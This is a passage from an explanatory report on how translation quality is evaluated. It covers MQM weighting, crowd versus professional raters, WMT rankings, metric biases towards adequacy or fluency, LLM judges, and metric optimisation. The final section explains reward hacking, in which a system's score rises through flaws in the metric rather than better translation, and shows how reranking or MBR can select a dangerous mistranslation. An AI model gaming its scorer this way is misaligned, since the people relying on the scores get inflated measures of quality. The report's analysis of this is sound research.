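| Neutral | 0 |
| Whole segment too garbled to mark | 25 |

An annotator would probably give "The patient should take aspirin before surgery" one major accuracy error for the missing "not". "The patient shall before the operation no aspirin take" conveys the meaning, but an annotator might mark three minor errors, for "shall", for the position of "before the operation" and for the position of "take". A stricter annotator might mark the word order as one major grammar error and "shall" as a minor one. The scores then depend on how many points a major error costs:

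| Translation | Marks | Major = 1 | Major = 5 | Major = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The patient should take aspirin before surgery | 1 major | 1 | 5 | 10 |
| The patient shall before the operation no aspirin take | 3 minor | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| The same clumsy sentence, stricter annotator | 1 major, 1 minor | 2 | 6 | 11 |

At the standard weight of 5 for a major error, the clumsy sentence scores better than the dangerous one, with 3 penalty points against 5. The dangerous sentence would score better if major and minor errors had the same weight. It would also score better, whatever the weight, if the annotator classed the word order error as major. The definition of a major error allows this, but annotators in the study seldom did it, classing only 5% of the grammar errors in German and 18% of those in English as major.

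The five-error limit caps the penalty for minor errors at 5 points per segment, so a single major error always counts at least as much as any number of minor ones. But the scale doesn't distinguish a reversed medical instruction from any other major error. Many versions of MQM have a "critical" severity for such errors, which a hospital would want. Freitag and colleagues dropped it because what counts as critical depends on the context, and they expected the choice to be highly subjective.

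They chose the weights by testing combinations in which a major error counted for between 1 and 10 points. For each combination, they drew 10,000 random variants of the test set and counted how often the systems kept exactly the same order. The combination of 5, 1 and 0.1 gave the most stable order across both language pairs, and it also matched the ranking from a separate group of professionals who had given simple ratings. But the order stayed the same in only 39% of the German variants and 28% of the English ones. A stable ranking is a sensible aim for a competition, but it doesn't show that a major error does a reader five times as much harm as a minor one.

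### Ten translations, judged four ways

The translations came from WMT's 2020 news test, which had 1,418 segments from English into German and 2,000 from Chinese into English. Freitag and colleagues took ten translations of each set. Of the ten German translations, seven were by machines, two were ordinary human translations, and one was a human translation that linguists had reworded as freely as they could. Of the ten English translations, eight were by machines and two by humans.

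They then compared four sets of judgements:

- WMT's official scores from 0 to 100. For German, researchers and translators judged against the source. For English, crowd workers judged against a reference.
- Crowd workers' ratings from 0 to 6, with the source and the whole document on screen.
- Ratings on the same 0 to 6 scale, on the same kind of screen, by six professional translators for each language pair.
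- MQM annotations by another six professionals for each pair.

The table gives the rank of every human translation and of some of the machine ones, with 1 as the best:

| Translation | WMT | Crowd, 0–6 | Professionals, 0–6 | Professionals, MQM | MQM points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **English–German** | | | | | |
| Human B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Human A | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0.91 |
| Human, reworded | 10 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 1.41 |
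| Tohoku (machine) | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 2.02 |
| **Chinese–English** | | | | | |
| Human A | not rated | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3.43 |
| Human B | 9 | 7 | 2 | 2 | 3.62 |
| VolcTrans (machine) | 1 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 5.03 |
| THUNLP (machine) | 8 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 5.34 |

Both groups of professionals put every human translation above every machine translation. WMT's crowd workers put the only human translation they rated last of nine. (They probably didn't rate Human A because it was their reference.)

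The crowd workers who used the 0 to 6 scale mostly failed to tell the translations apart, rather than preferring machines. Their averages for Chinese–English ranged from 4.83 to 5.11, and the machine they ranked first scored 0.02 points higher than Human A. For German, their averages spanned 0.46 points, while the professionals' averages on the same scale spanned 1.84.

The reworded German translation is better evidence of a bias. It came last in WMT's ranking and fifth with the crowd workers, but the professionals placed it above all the machine translations. Freitag and colleagues take this to mean that crowd workers prefer literal translations, which are easier to check. That may be right, but the WMT raters who put it last included some translators. WMT also had fewer than one usable rating for every two segments, so its ranking may be partly noise.

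Human translators did better than machines on both accuracy and fluency, especially accuracy. Machine translations into German received 3.3 times as many penalty points for accuracy errors as the two ordinary human translations, and 2.1 times as many for fluency errors. For translations into English, the ratios were 1.5 and 1.1. In 2018, professionals who judged isolated sentences had found that the machine's weakness was fluency. The systems and texts were different, so the two results aren't directly comparable, but annotators who must mark every error probably check the meaning more closely.

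Accuracy errors also contribute most to the total scores. They were 42% of all the errors annotators marked in the German translations, but they account for 62% of the machine translations' points, because annotators rated 24% of accuracy errors as major, compared with only 2% of fluency errors. Among the German systems, eTranslation had slightly fewer fluency points than Tohoku's system (0.56 vs. 0.61) but more accuracy points (1.78 vs. 1.40). MQM ranked Tohoku's system higher, so it favoured the more adequate system in this discordant pair.

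Human translators did worse than machines on additions in both languages. Some of these additions may be the kind of helpful explanation Vasileva and Sim described, but MQM counts them as errors.

### Which difference between the groups matters?

Professional evaluations tend to differ from crowd evaluations in several ways at once. The raters have more expertise, usually see the source instead of a reference, may see the whole document, and may have to mark errors. Researchers have tested most of these differences separately, though some better than others.

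Comparing the two sets of 0 to 6 ratings shows the effect of expertise. Both groups used the same scale and saw the source text and the whole document, but only the professionals rated the human translations highest. So expertise can change the verdict without any error marking. The comparison is imperfect because each Chinese–English segment had three professional ratings but only one crowd rating. But German had three of each, and the crowd workers still rated two machines above the reworded translation. Toral's group found a similar difference between experts and non-experts in 2018. Expertise here could also include patience, since professionals may simply read both texts more carefully.

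Switching from simple ratings to error marking changed the results much less. Different professionals did the simple ratings and the MQM annotation, yet both groups ranked the human translations in the same places. Some of their agreement about the machine systems is built in, because the MQM weights were chosen partly to match the simple ratings. The human translations' lead doesn't depend on those weights. In German, the human translations had fewer penalty points than any machine system for both major and minor errors. In English, Human B had slightly more minor errors than the machines, but even if a major error counted for only 1 point, Human B would average about 1.4 penalty points and the best machine about 1.6.

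In Läubli's experiment, the professionals preferred the human translations for adequacy only when they saw whole articles. But context can't explain the gap in the 2020 data, because all four groups of raters saw the document.

The effect of the source is the least settled. Ma and colleagues found no large general bias from the reference, but they tested only machine translations. *Audio-Based Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Machine Translation Quality* (2025), which studied German-to-English translations, reports that crowd workers rank human translations lower when they diverge from the reference and favour literal machine translations. The same preference can appear without a reference, since WMT's German raters worked from the source and still put the reworded translation last.

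### What error marking leaves to judgement

Two annotators who mark errors in the same translation often mark different words and choose different error types and severities. Freitag and colleagues measured agreement by sorting MQM scores into seven bands, and got 0.58 for German and 0.41 for English. Professionals who gave simple ratings agreed at 0.30 and 0.17. The bands may have raised the MQM figures, because a segment with one minor error falls in the same band as a segment with one major error. In the German data most averages were below 3 points, so many differences over severity would not have counted as disagreements.

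Annotators also differed in how strict they were. For Chinese–English, the most lenient gave an average of 3.50 penalty points per segment and the strictest 6.27. This has little effect on the ranking, because each annotator judged all ten versions of a document, and a strict annotator was strict with all of them. It matters more when meaning and style are scored separately. For fluency, one annotator gave 0.33 points per segment and another 1.13.

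Simple scores from professionals can be even noisier. In *Hy-MT3*, Tencent's Hunyuan team (2026) had ten professional annotators score 651 translations between Chinese and English from 0 to 100. The ten scores for the same translation had an average standard deviation of about 16 points. English translation experts then revised the scores to produce a final ordering. The average annotator agreed with that ordering on only 55% of pairs, even though the experts had started from the annotators' scores. Professional translators don't necessarily rate consistently, and evaluations with few raters should allow for that.

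MQM also cost three times as much as simple ratings by professionals, which cost about the same as those by crowd workers. An evaluator who can't afford MQM therefore has little reason to go back to crowd workers. Freitag and colleagues thought simple professional ratings were good enough for a competition like WMT, and recommended MQM for telling close systems apart. Their example of such a case is weak, because the gap between the two Chinese–English systems was about a third of the spread among all eight machines on both scales. They note that the gap was only 0.04 points on the simple scale and larger in MQM, but MQM's scale is much longer.

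Marking errors is especially limited as a way to judge literature, because a translation can be free of errors and still be dull. In 2024, Ran Zhang and colleagues tested this on published translations of fiction. When students marked errors using MQM, they preferred the published human translation to the best machine translations less than half the time. Students who picked the best and worst versions preferred the human one in most cases, and so did professionals who gave overall ratings. The students could evidently recognise the better translation, but listing its errors didn't capture what made it better.

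A scheme could also give credit for good passages. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial of this on 40 documents translated from English into Serbian. A researcher with translation experience marked both errors and passages that were exceptionally idiomatic while keeping the meaning. The idiomatic passages made up about 4.2% of the words in the human translation, 3.5% in Gemini 2.5 Pro's and 5.7% in GemTrans's, although GemTrans made many grammatical errors. Gemini still had a better overall score and a lower error rate than the human translator. So in this case, a failure to credit good style doesn't fully explain the machine's lead, although this finding rests on one person's judgement.

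*Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) similarly criticises MQM and its cheaper successor for focusing strongly on accuracy. In that study's annotations of WMT's 2024 data, machine translations had overtaken the human reference on accuracy. If machines improved most in accuracy, a scheme that gives it most of the weight will favour them.

### Error Span Annotation

Error Span Annotation (ESA), which Tom Kocmi and colleagues introduced in 2024, is a cheaper successor to MQM. Annotators highlight errors and mark them as major or minor, as in MQM, but don't classify them by type. They then score the segment from 0 to 100 themselves. The idea is that a rater who has just highlighted the errors will give a better-informed score than one who has only read the text.

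In the aspirin example, an ESA annotator would highlight "should take" as a major error and then decide how much it lowers the score. A formula no longer guarantees a deduction of at least 5 points. Because ESA doesn't record error types, it also gives no separate scores for adequacy and fluency. WMT's main evaluation therefore mixes the two again, as its sentence rankings did from 2008, although anyone can still classify the highlighted words later.

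In 2025, WMT used ESA for 14 language pairs and MQM for English–Korean and Japanese–Chinese. Kocmi and colleagues describe the ESA annotators in general as professional translators, but their details by language show a more varied group. Some were professionals with up to 25 years of experience, while others were university linguists, researchers and students. Six language pairs relied on what the organisers call a "paid expert crowd" of bilingual people who had performed well on a work platform.

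The quality of the marks varied too. Correlations between annotators on the same texts ranged from 0.17 for Maasai to 0.96 for Egyptian Arabic. Agreement was easy for Egyptian Arabic because many systems wrote standard Arabic instead and scored close to zero, so the high correlation doesn't necessarily reflect unusual care. For English–Ukrainian, the two annotators averaged 0.3 seconds per source word, barely enough time to read the source once, let alone compare it with a translation. In the Serbian data, the researcher found that annotators had left some non-existent words unmarked and marked some correct passages as wrong.

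In *Contrastive ESA*, Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026) tried to make the method faster and more consistent by showing several translations of a document on the same screen. They also labeled the score ranges. A translation gets 0 to 20 if it violates the meaning or is largely missing or incoherent, and 65 to 80 if it conveys nearly everything with minor awkwardness. A rater who follows these labels would put the dangerous aspirin sentence at the bottom of the scale.

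When annotators saw one translation at a time, the new labels and a better tutorial reduced the average difference between two annotators' scores from 15.9 to 13.4 points, but annotation took slightly longer. In a larger test with professional translators, showing three translations together instead of one cut the time per segment from 77.8 to 53.7 seconds and the difference between annotators from 20.0 to 17.0 points. A translation scored slightly lower beside a stronger one, but the ranking of systems changed little because each translation appeared beside various others.

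### Where human translations rank now

The professionals preferred human translation in 2021, but by 2024 they rated some machine translations higher. Kim, Park and Kim (2026), in *REBEAL*, collected the rankings of the human references in WMT's MQM evaluations. In 2022 and 2023, the human reference came first in five of six language pairs. In 2024, it came first in none of three. The two German references finished sixth and ninth out of 19, the Spanish one eighth out of 15 and the Chinese one second out of 15. Over the three years, between 19% and 87% of the reference segments contained at least one marked error, depending on the language pair.

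Kim and colleagues conclude that the human reference is no longer the best translation available. That is clearly true for some language pairs, but three pairs from one year are a small basis for a general claim. In 2025, human translations came first in Japanese–Chinese and tied for first in English–Korean, the two pairs that WMT evaluated with MQM.

Across all the 2025 evaluations, human translations were in the top group in six of the 15 pairs that had one. These are some of the results:

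| Language pair | Human score | Best machine score | Place of the human translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| English–Icelandic | 87.5 | 77.6 | 1 |
| English–Estonian | 83.1 | 78.8 | 1 |
| English–Japanese | 89.2 | 85.8 | 1 |
| English–Czech | 84.5 | 88.7 | 3–4 |
| English–Russian | 70.5 | 83.4 | 9–11 |
| English–Chinese | 82.1 | 88.4 | 11–13 |

The place is given as a range where neighbouring systems were too close to rank. Scores from different rows aren't comparable, because the annotators and systems differed. A translation can also place well without being usable. In English–Maasai, the human translation came second to Gemini with a score of 9.6 out of 100.

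The 2025 results also show a pattern that Kocmi and colleagues don't discuss. Among language pairs with a human translation, that translation came first or tied for first in five of the six judged by professional translators or, for Chinese and Japanese, by professional translators and linguists. It did so in only one of the nine judged by the paid crowd or the university group. This looks like the 2021 gap, but the languages could explain it just as well. Professionals judged Icelandic and Estonian, where machine translation is weaker, while the crowd judged Russian and Ukrainian, where it is strong. The same group of annotators also judged both Chinese and Japanese, and the human translation lost badly in one and won in the other.

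Different groups of professionals can also reach different verdicts. To test their new method, Zouhar and colleagues reused part of the English–Japanese data, in which the official evaluation had ranked the human translation first. Their professional translators ranked it fifth when they saw one translation at a time and third when they saw three or four. The reused texts were news, social media and speech, and the absence of the official test's fiction may have helped the machines. But the gap between the human translation and the best machine was never more than about 5 points, while two annotators typically differed by 17 to 20 points on the same segment, so these rankings are weak evidence of who translates better.

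The human translations in these tests are also not the best that people can do. WMT commissions them from professionals, but Kocmi and colleagues note that they don't necessarily get the editing that published or legally certified translations do. Each one is also compared with the best of about 18 systems. It is fair to conclude that the best machines now match or beat an ordinary commissioned translation in many widely used languages, but an edited human translation may still be better.

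WMT (2026) announced that it was changing its evaluation again that year. People would compare several translations at once, using a method based on ESA, and would judge nearly all the systems instead of only those that metrics had picked out. WMT also encouraged the translators who produced references to start from a machine translation and correct it. *In the Blind* (Kanojia, Lo and colleagues, 2026) counts ten language pairs that have no human translation of any kind, so people and machines can't be compared on those pairs.

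*FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) describes an LLM judge that ranked the 2026 translations without seeing a reference. The corrected machine translations had an average rank of 1.3, and those people wrote from scratch averaged 13.3. Translators who correct a draft may well produce better work than those who start from nothing. But corrected machine output also tends to follow the structure of the source, and the judge may prefer this and penalise freer translations, as the crowd workers did with the reworded German translation. Deciding between these explanations requires human judgements of the same translations, preferably from professionals who can recognise a free translation as correct.

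## Do learned metrics such as COMET favour fluent text or correct text?

COMET is a metric trained on human ratings of translations. It can give a high score to a good paraphrase that BLEU would mark down, but it could also inherit the raters' mistakes, including any tendency to trust fluent text. On average, COMET and most other current metrics agree with adequacy more often than with fluency, though they still miss many individual mistranslations.

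### How learned metrics work

COMET uses a multilingual encoder, a neural network that turns a text into a list of numbers called an embedding. Texts with similar meanings tend to get similar embeddings, even in different languages. COMET computes embeddings for the source, the translation and the reference, and the network's last part, the regression layer, combines them into a score. During training, developers adjust the network until its scores come close to the scores people gave the same translations.

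BLEU gave "Before the operation the patient is to avoid aspirin" a 0, but COMET should rate it highly because the sentence's embedding should be close to the reference's. "The patient should take aspirin before surgery" is harder for COMET to judge. It leaves out the reference's "not", but most of the sentence is the same, so the embedding may change only a little.

According to Lavie and colleagues, the widely used version COMET-22 was trained on WMT's direct assessments from 2017 to 2019 and one other collection of ratings. In those years WMT asked raters only about adequacy, which is a reason to expect COMET-22 to favour adequacy.

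Google's metric MetricX is a larger language model trained further on human scores. In *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval*, Juraska, Domhan and colleagues describe a version built on the open model Gemma 3. They trained it first on direct assessments, then on a mixture of direct assessments and MQM scores, which include penalties for poor fluency.

CometKiwi, the quality estimation counterpart of COMET, uses only the source and the translation. *PEAR*, by Proietti, Grundkiewicz and Post, compares two translations of the same source and predicts which is better and by how much. An LLM judge needs no training on ratings because the evaluator describes the task in a prompt. The judge can be a fairly small open model rather than a huge commercial one. In *CompactQE*, Guttmann, Fraś and colleagues had such models produce a score, a list of errors and a corrected translation in one step.

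### When adequacy and fluency disagree

Pairwise accuracy is the share of system pairs in which a metric and the human scores favour the same system. Suppose annotators and a metric score three systems as follows, with fewer penalty points being better:

| System | Adequacy points | Fluency points | Total points | Metric score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 1.2 | 2.2 | 84 |
| B | 2.0 | 0.6 | 2.6 | 86 |
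| C | 3.0 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 79 |

The metric and the total both rank A and B above C, but they rank A and B differently, so the metric's pairwise accuracy is 2/3, or 67%. This figure doesn't show what kind of mistake the metric made. A and B are a discordant pair, in which A is more adequate and B more fluent, and the metric ranked B higher. The pairs involving C don't show whether the metric favours adequacy or fluency, because C is worse on both.

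Shayegh and colleagues separated the two kinds of pair in five sets of MQM data from WMT 2023 and 2024, with 463 system pairs in all. Between 26% and 33% of the pairs in each set were discordant. They also trained two metrics of their own as extreme cases. AdequacyX learned only from adequacy errors, and FluencyX learned only from fluency errors and had neither the source nor the reference. These are some of the results, averaged over the five sets:

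| Scorer | Agrees with adequacy in discordant pairs | Correct in the other pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators' total MQM score | 86% | 100% |
| CometKiwi XXL | 78% | 92% |
| BLEU | 71% | 74% |
| COMET-22 | 67% | 90% |
| AdequacyX | 65% | 93% |
| MetricX-24 | 64% | 94% |
| Perplexity from the language model Gemma 3 | 38% | 81% |
| FluencyX | 22% | 84% |

All 11 metrics that used a source or a reference agreed with adequacy in more than half of the discordant pairs. The two metrics that used only the translation agreed more often with fluency.

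The order within the table is much less certain. Each set had only 17 to 38 discordant pairs, so a single pair changes that set's percentage by about 3 to 6 points. The gap between COMET-22 and MetricX-24 could easily be chance. AdequacyX ranks below BLEU even though it was trained only on adequacy errors. BLEU's 71% doesn't make it a good measure of adequacy, since it ranked the wrong system higher in about a quarter of the pairs where one system was better in both adequacy and fluency.

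COMET-22 agreed with fluency in 33% of discordant pairs and the annotators' MQM total did so in only 14%, but the metric's disagreements with the total are probably ordinary mistakes more than a preference for fluent text. Shayegh and colleagues also compared translations of the same segment that had equal fluency scores but different adequacy scores, and the reverse. On average, one penalty point for adequacy lowered COMET-22's score by 0.010 and one for fluency lowered it by 0.006. For MetricX-24, the figures were 0.379 and 0.257. The MQM total counts both kinds of point equally, so both metrics give fluency less weight relative to adequacy than the total does.

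### How the choice of systems tilts the test

Researchers decide which metrics to trust by comparing their scores with human scores, a process called meta-evaluation. WMT's meta-evaluation on MQM data uses the total score, which is roughly the adequacy points plus the fluency points, so the part that varies more between systems has more influence on the ranking. Suppose three systems have 1, 2 and 3 points for adequacy and 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4 for fluency. Their totals are 1.6, 2.5 and 3.4. This order matches adequacy and reverses fluency, so a perfect fluency metric would have a pairwise accuracy of zero.

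The real data show a weaker form of the same pattern. In the five sets that Shayegh and colleagues used, the variance between systems was three times as large for adequacy scores (0.36) as for fluency scores (0.12). Ranking systems by adequacy alone matched the ranking by total score in 96% of pairs, and ranking by fluency alone matched it in 76%. A metric that measured adequacy perfectly and fluency not at all would therefore look almost perfect.

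Part of the tilt towards adequacy comes from MQM, since annotators penalise adequacy errors more heavily than fluency errors. Shayegh and colleagues accept this part as the experts' view of what matters. The rest comes from the systems in the test. If they are about equally fluent but differ in accuracy, fluency does little to distinguish them.

To measure the second part, they divided the variation between systems by the variation within each system's scores, a ratio called the F-statistic. Doubling every adequacy penalty would multiply both kinds of variation by four, so the ratio would stay the same. It averaged 38.5 for adequacy and 7.7 for fluency, so they concluded that WMT's systems differed more in adequacy. But inconsistent annotation also lowers the ratio, by adding variation within each system's scores. It may explain part of the difference, since annotators can differ a lot over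 fluency, as they did in Freitag and colleagues' 2021 data.

Their balanced test replaces the real systems with artificial ones. They ranked the existing translations of each segment by adequacy. The first artificial system contains the most adequate translation of every segment, the second contains the second most adequate, and so on. They built another set the same way from the fluency scores, then tested the metrics on both sets together.

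The balanced test ranked the metrics differently. By pairwise accuracy, CometKiwi XXL fell from first to seventh of 13, while a version of MetricX trained only on MQM scores rose from seventh to third. AdequacyX rose from fourth to first and FluencyX stayed near the bottom, so the test didn't simply reward fluency. The total score still agreed with adequacy in 74% of discordant pairs, because the penalties hadn't changed. COMET-22 agreed with adequacy in 73% and MetricX-24 in 70%, both slightly more than before, so their lean towards adequacy doesn't seem to depend on WMT's choice of systems.

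No developer could build a system that always produced the third most adequate translation, and Shayegh and colleagues acknowledge that the test may not represent real situations. They also take no position on how much adequacy should count. A hospital would probably want a test that favours adequacy. A metric can do very well in WMT's evaluation while barely penalising clumsy prose, which matters to a publisher choosing a metric for novels.

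### Missing the error in a single sentence

A metric can rank systems correctly and still miss many of their errors. Suppose system A makes 100 serious errors of meaning in a test and system B makes 150. A metric that misses a third of them at random will detect about 67 and 100, and will correctly rank A higher. But it will have missed about 33 of A's errors, and one of those could be the error in the aspirin instruction.

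Rare errors hardly affect a system's average even when the metric penalizes them. The missing "not" counts for 5 MQM points. At the average rate of 0.010 per point, COMET-22 would lower that segment's score by 0.05, and the average over 1,000 segments by 0.00005. Lavie and colleagues estimated that two systems have to differ by 0.017 in COMET-22 before there is an 80% chance that their human scores also differ significantly. It would take about 340 such errors in the 1,000 segments to produce that difference.

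Researchers look for these gaps with challenge sets, which contain errors of known types. In 2022, Chantal Amrhein and Rico Sennrich used COMET to choose among many candidate translations and found that it wasn't sensitive enough to wrong numbers and names. ACES, a large challenge set from the same year, pairs a correct translation with an incorrect one and tests whether a metric scores the correct one higher. The aspirin sentences would make a good pair. The correct translation would be "Before the operation the patient is to avoid aspirin", and the incorrect one would be "The patient should take aspirin before surgery", which is much closer to the wording of the reference. Challenge sets are meant to be difficult, so they can show that a weakness exists but not how often it matters in ordinary text. Lavie and colleagues report that the 2025 challenge sets still exposed major weaknesses,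 including metrics giving too much credit to fluent text that had little to do with the source.

Results on ordinary text also show how little metrics can tell about a single translation. Zhan, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Translation Evaluators?*, tested metrics and language models on WMT's 2024 data. One of their measures takes two translations of the same segment and checks whether the metric agrees with the annotators about which is better, or that they are equally good. The evaluators choose how small a difference in metric scores counts as a tie, using whatever threshold gives the metric its best result. Several weak models got exactly 42.9%, 68.0% and 43.5% in the three language pairs, which is presumably what a metric would get for calling every pair a tie. The better ones improved on that only modestly:

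| Scorer | English–German | English–Spanish | Japanese–Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probable result of calling every pair a tie | 42.9% | 68.0% | 43.5% |
| BLEU | 43.1% | 68.0% | 43.5% |
| COMET-22 | 48.2% | 68.3% | 49.6% |
| xCOMET, a version that also marks errors | 53.0% | 68.8% | 51.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro as a judge | 51.2% | 68.0% | 53.1% |

People don't always agree on severe errors either. Lavie and colleagues tested how well metrics could identify translations that one annotator had scored below 10 out of 100. They used F1, which is high only if a metric finds most of the bad translations and raises few false alarms. For English–Russian, the best metrics reached 16% and a second human annotator reached 13%. A metric that used only the source, without the translation, also reached 13%. The human scores must be part of the problem.

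### Metrics that never use the source

In 2024, Stefano Perrella and colleagues showed that a metric can agree well with human scores even when its only input is the translation. Such a metric would give "The patient should take aspirin before surgery" the same score whether the German source recommends aspirin or forbids it.

WMT included a metric of this kind in 2025 because a test on which it does well may be too easy. Lavie and colleagues note that it ranked low, as they had hoped. But it did better than CometKiwi, which uses the source. It scored 0.572 for agreement with people about which systems were better, and CometKiwi scored 0.526. Ignoring the translations altogether gave 0.509. The gap between the two metrics widened, to 0.684 against 0.551, when the organisers left out systems whose developers had probably tuned them to metrics.

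A metric that doesn't see the source is in the same position as readers who believe fluent mistranslations. It can still often pick the better system, because adequacy and fluency favour the same system in about seven pairs out of ten. It may also have learned that certain odd phrases often accompany errors. Good overall agreement with human judgments is therefore weak evidence that a metric compares meanings. Pairs where adequacy and fluency disagree are more informative, and on those FluencyX and Gemma's perplexity mostly ranked the more fluent system higher.

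### LLM judges in 2025 and 2026

LLM judges ranked systems very well in WMT's 2025 evaluation but did poorly at comparing individual translations, or segments. GPT-4.1's system rankings matched human judgments best, but it scored only 0.489 for segments, behind chrF (0.554) and COMET-22 (0.539). Claude 4 scored 0.833 for systems and 0.352 for segments. Lavie and colleagues suggest that the year's unusual results may be due to the deliberately difficult texts, the paragraph-length segments and the wider range of languages, but say more analysis is needed.

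The judges of 2026 did better. *Hy-MT3* reproduces these figures from WMT's 2026 results for eight translation directions:

| Scorer | Agreement on segments | Agreement on systems |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash as a judge | 0.736 | 0.924 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol as a judge | 0.735 | 0.920 |
| COMET-22 | 0.610 | 0.862 |
| chrF | 0.601 | 0.890 |
| CometKiwi-22 | 0.426 | 0.724 |

Neither judge used a reference translation. WMT measured segment-level agreement differently in the two years, so the change in order may be due partly to the new measure and partly to better models.

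Tencent's team also reports that its LLM judge is far more consistent than its ten professional annotators. Over ten runs, the judge's scores for the same translation had an average standard deviation of 3.3 points, about a fifth of the annotators'. But all ten runs use the same judge, and if it overrates fluent text, it will do so in every run.

Extra reasoning doesn't necessarily make a model better at judging translations. Zhan and colleagues tested models that write out a long chain of thought before answering. Averaged over systems and segments, DeepSeek-R1 scored 68.8 and QwQ 32B scored 68.3, about the same as COMET-22 at 68.9. In nearly half of the comparisons, a reasoning model did significantly worse than the ordinary model it was based on. The amount of reasoning was also only weakly related to how hard a translation was to judge.

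Zhan and colleagues say that reasoning models suffer from "overestimation", but they don't make clear what the models overestimate. The word suggests scores that are too high, yet in their example the models found errors in translations that people had marked as error-free. Training on about 12,000 examples that listed the errors and then calculated the score brought the models' scores closer to the human ones. QwQ's average rose from 68.3 to 72.2, with roughly one thirty-fifth as much reasoning. Most of the remaining disagreements with people were over minor errors, especially minor mistranslations.

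The study also found that the better input depended on model size. The larger models, QwQ and DeepSeek-R1, did better with the source than with a reference. A model with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) scored 54.9 with the source and 61.1 with the reference, probably because it couldn't compare meaning across languages well.

Two studies from October 2026 examined which errors LLM judges find. Almaghout, Federmann and Gao (2026), in *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*, compared four models with human annotators. On WMT's 2023 data, they measured how well two annotators, or a model and an annotator, marked the same passages with the same type of error. The figures are F1 scores, where 1 would be perfect agreement:

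| Error type | Two people | Gemini 2.5 Flash and a person | Other three models and a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistranslation | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.32 to 0.37 |
| Omission | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.06 to 0.15 |
| Awkward phrasing | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.01 to 0.12 |
| Punctuation | 0.28 | 0.04 | 0.02 to 0.06 |

The models came close to human agreement on mistranslations but were much worse on punctuation, and most were also worse on awkward phrasing. This is some evidence against their mainly favouring fluent text. But they were also weak on omissions, which can leave a sentence that reads well. These weren't the newest models of 2026, and three of the four ran with little or no reasoning.

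In one case the models gave too much weight to meaning. About 60% of the translations that should have been in Egyptian Arabic at WMT 2025 were in standard Arabic, and the annotators gave these a zero. The models had the same instructions but gave them high scores because they were accurate.

Popov, Bokhyan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prompts*, studied how the design of a judge affects its results, mainly on 600 translations from English into Russian. Several professional linguists annotated each translation under the RATE scheme, which scores accuracy and fluency separately. Changing only the instructions given to GPT-5.2 raised its F1 for finding errors from about 27% to 39%. Adding examples helped if several experts had agreed on the annotations, but examples from WMT's ordinary annotations made the judge slightly worse than having none. Two well-chosen examples worked about as well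 as four.

Design made a large difference to severe errors, which matter most for a case like the aspirin instruction:

| Scorer | Severe errors found | Severe flags that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| A second expert | 65% | 65% |
| xCOMET-XXL | 34% | 37% |
| GPT-5.4 with an older standard prompt | 45% | 51% |
| GPT-5.4 with the improved prompt and two examples | 75% | 64% |
| Three models, with their reports merged by a fourth call | 82% | 71% |

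An error counted as found if the judge marked any part of it, even if it labelled the error minor. The best judge missed nearly one in five severe errors, but it found more of them than a second expert did. It cost about $1,720 for 10,000 translations, compared with $48,920 for one pass by an expert.

The judges also compared pairs of translations on accuracy and fluency separately. On accuracy, Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with the experts in 68% of pairs, and the experts agreed with one another in 67%. On fluency, the figures were 71% and 70%. With 300 pairs, differences this small could easily be due to chance. The figures can't show whether fluent wording raised the judge's accuracy scores, because a judge could do fairly well on both by getting the pairs right where the same translation is more accurate and more fluent.

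The order in which translations appear can also influence judges that compare them. Sproat, Zhao and Jones (2025), in *TransEvalnia*, found this with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Qwen 2.5, and reduced the problem by having the model assess each translation separately before comparing the assessments point by point. Popov and colleagues found no significant order effect with newer models. In their tests, showing judges two translations together improved the rankings for accuracy and fluency, but the judges found fewer individual errors.

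The improved judges also worked in other languages, but with more false alarms. For English–Chinese, the three-model judge found 60% of the severe errors in WMT's annotations, compared with 18% for a second annotator. But only 9% of the errors it marked matched one the first annotator had marked. Some of the other 91% may have been real errors, because WMT's annotators in that test marked far fewer errors than the Russian experts did.

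## What happens when a translation system is optimised for a metric?

Developers use metrics to compare finished systems, but also to pick translations and train new systems, which makes a metric's flaws more harmful. Suppose one translation in 100 is bad but mistakenly gets a very high score. These errors hardly change a system's average score. But if a system writes 128 candidate translations of a sentence, there is about a 72% chance that at least one is such an error, and a program that keeps the highest-scoring candidate will probably choose it. Researchers call it reward hacking when a score rises because of flaws in the scorer rather than better work.

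### Three ways to raise a score

The simplest method is reranking. The system generates many candidate translations, a quality estimation metric scores each one against the source, and the user gets the one with the best score.

Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding uses a metric that needs a reference. A new text has no reference, so the candidates serve as references for one another. MBR chooses the translation

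h* = argmax over h in H of (1/|H|) × Σ u(h, y), summed over all y in H

where H is the set of candidates and u(h, y) is the metric's score for candidate h with candidate y as the reference. In other words, it chooses the candidate that is most like the others according to the metric. This works if the system writes correct translations more often than it repeats any one mistake.

Here are three candidates for the aspirin instruction. For u, take a simple measure of word overlap, which is twice the number of shared words divided by the total number of words in both sentences:

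| Candidate | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: the patient should not take aspirin before surgery | 1 | 0.93 | 0.47 | 0.80 |
| B: the patient should take aspirin before surgery | 0.93 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.81 |
| C: before the operation the patient is to avoid aspirin | 0.47 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.66 |

MBR selects B, the dangerous translation, although A and C are both correct. B wins only because it is one word shorter than A, which slightly raises its overlap with C. A learned metric should give A and C a high similarity score because they mean the same thing, but MBR could still select B if the metric barely penalised the missing "not".

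Reinforcement learning changes the system itself. During training, the system translates each sentence several times, the metric scores the translations, and the training program makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. This takes more computation at the start, but the trained system then needs to write only one translation. MBR has to compare the candidates every time, and 1,000 candidates require a million comparisons for each sentence.

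### Better translations and inflated scores

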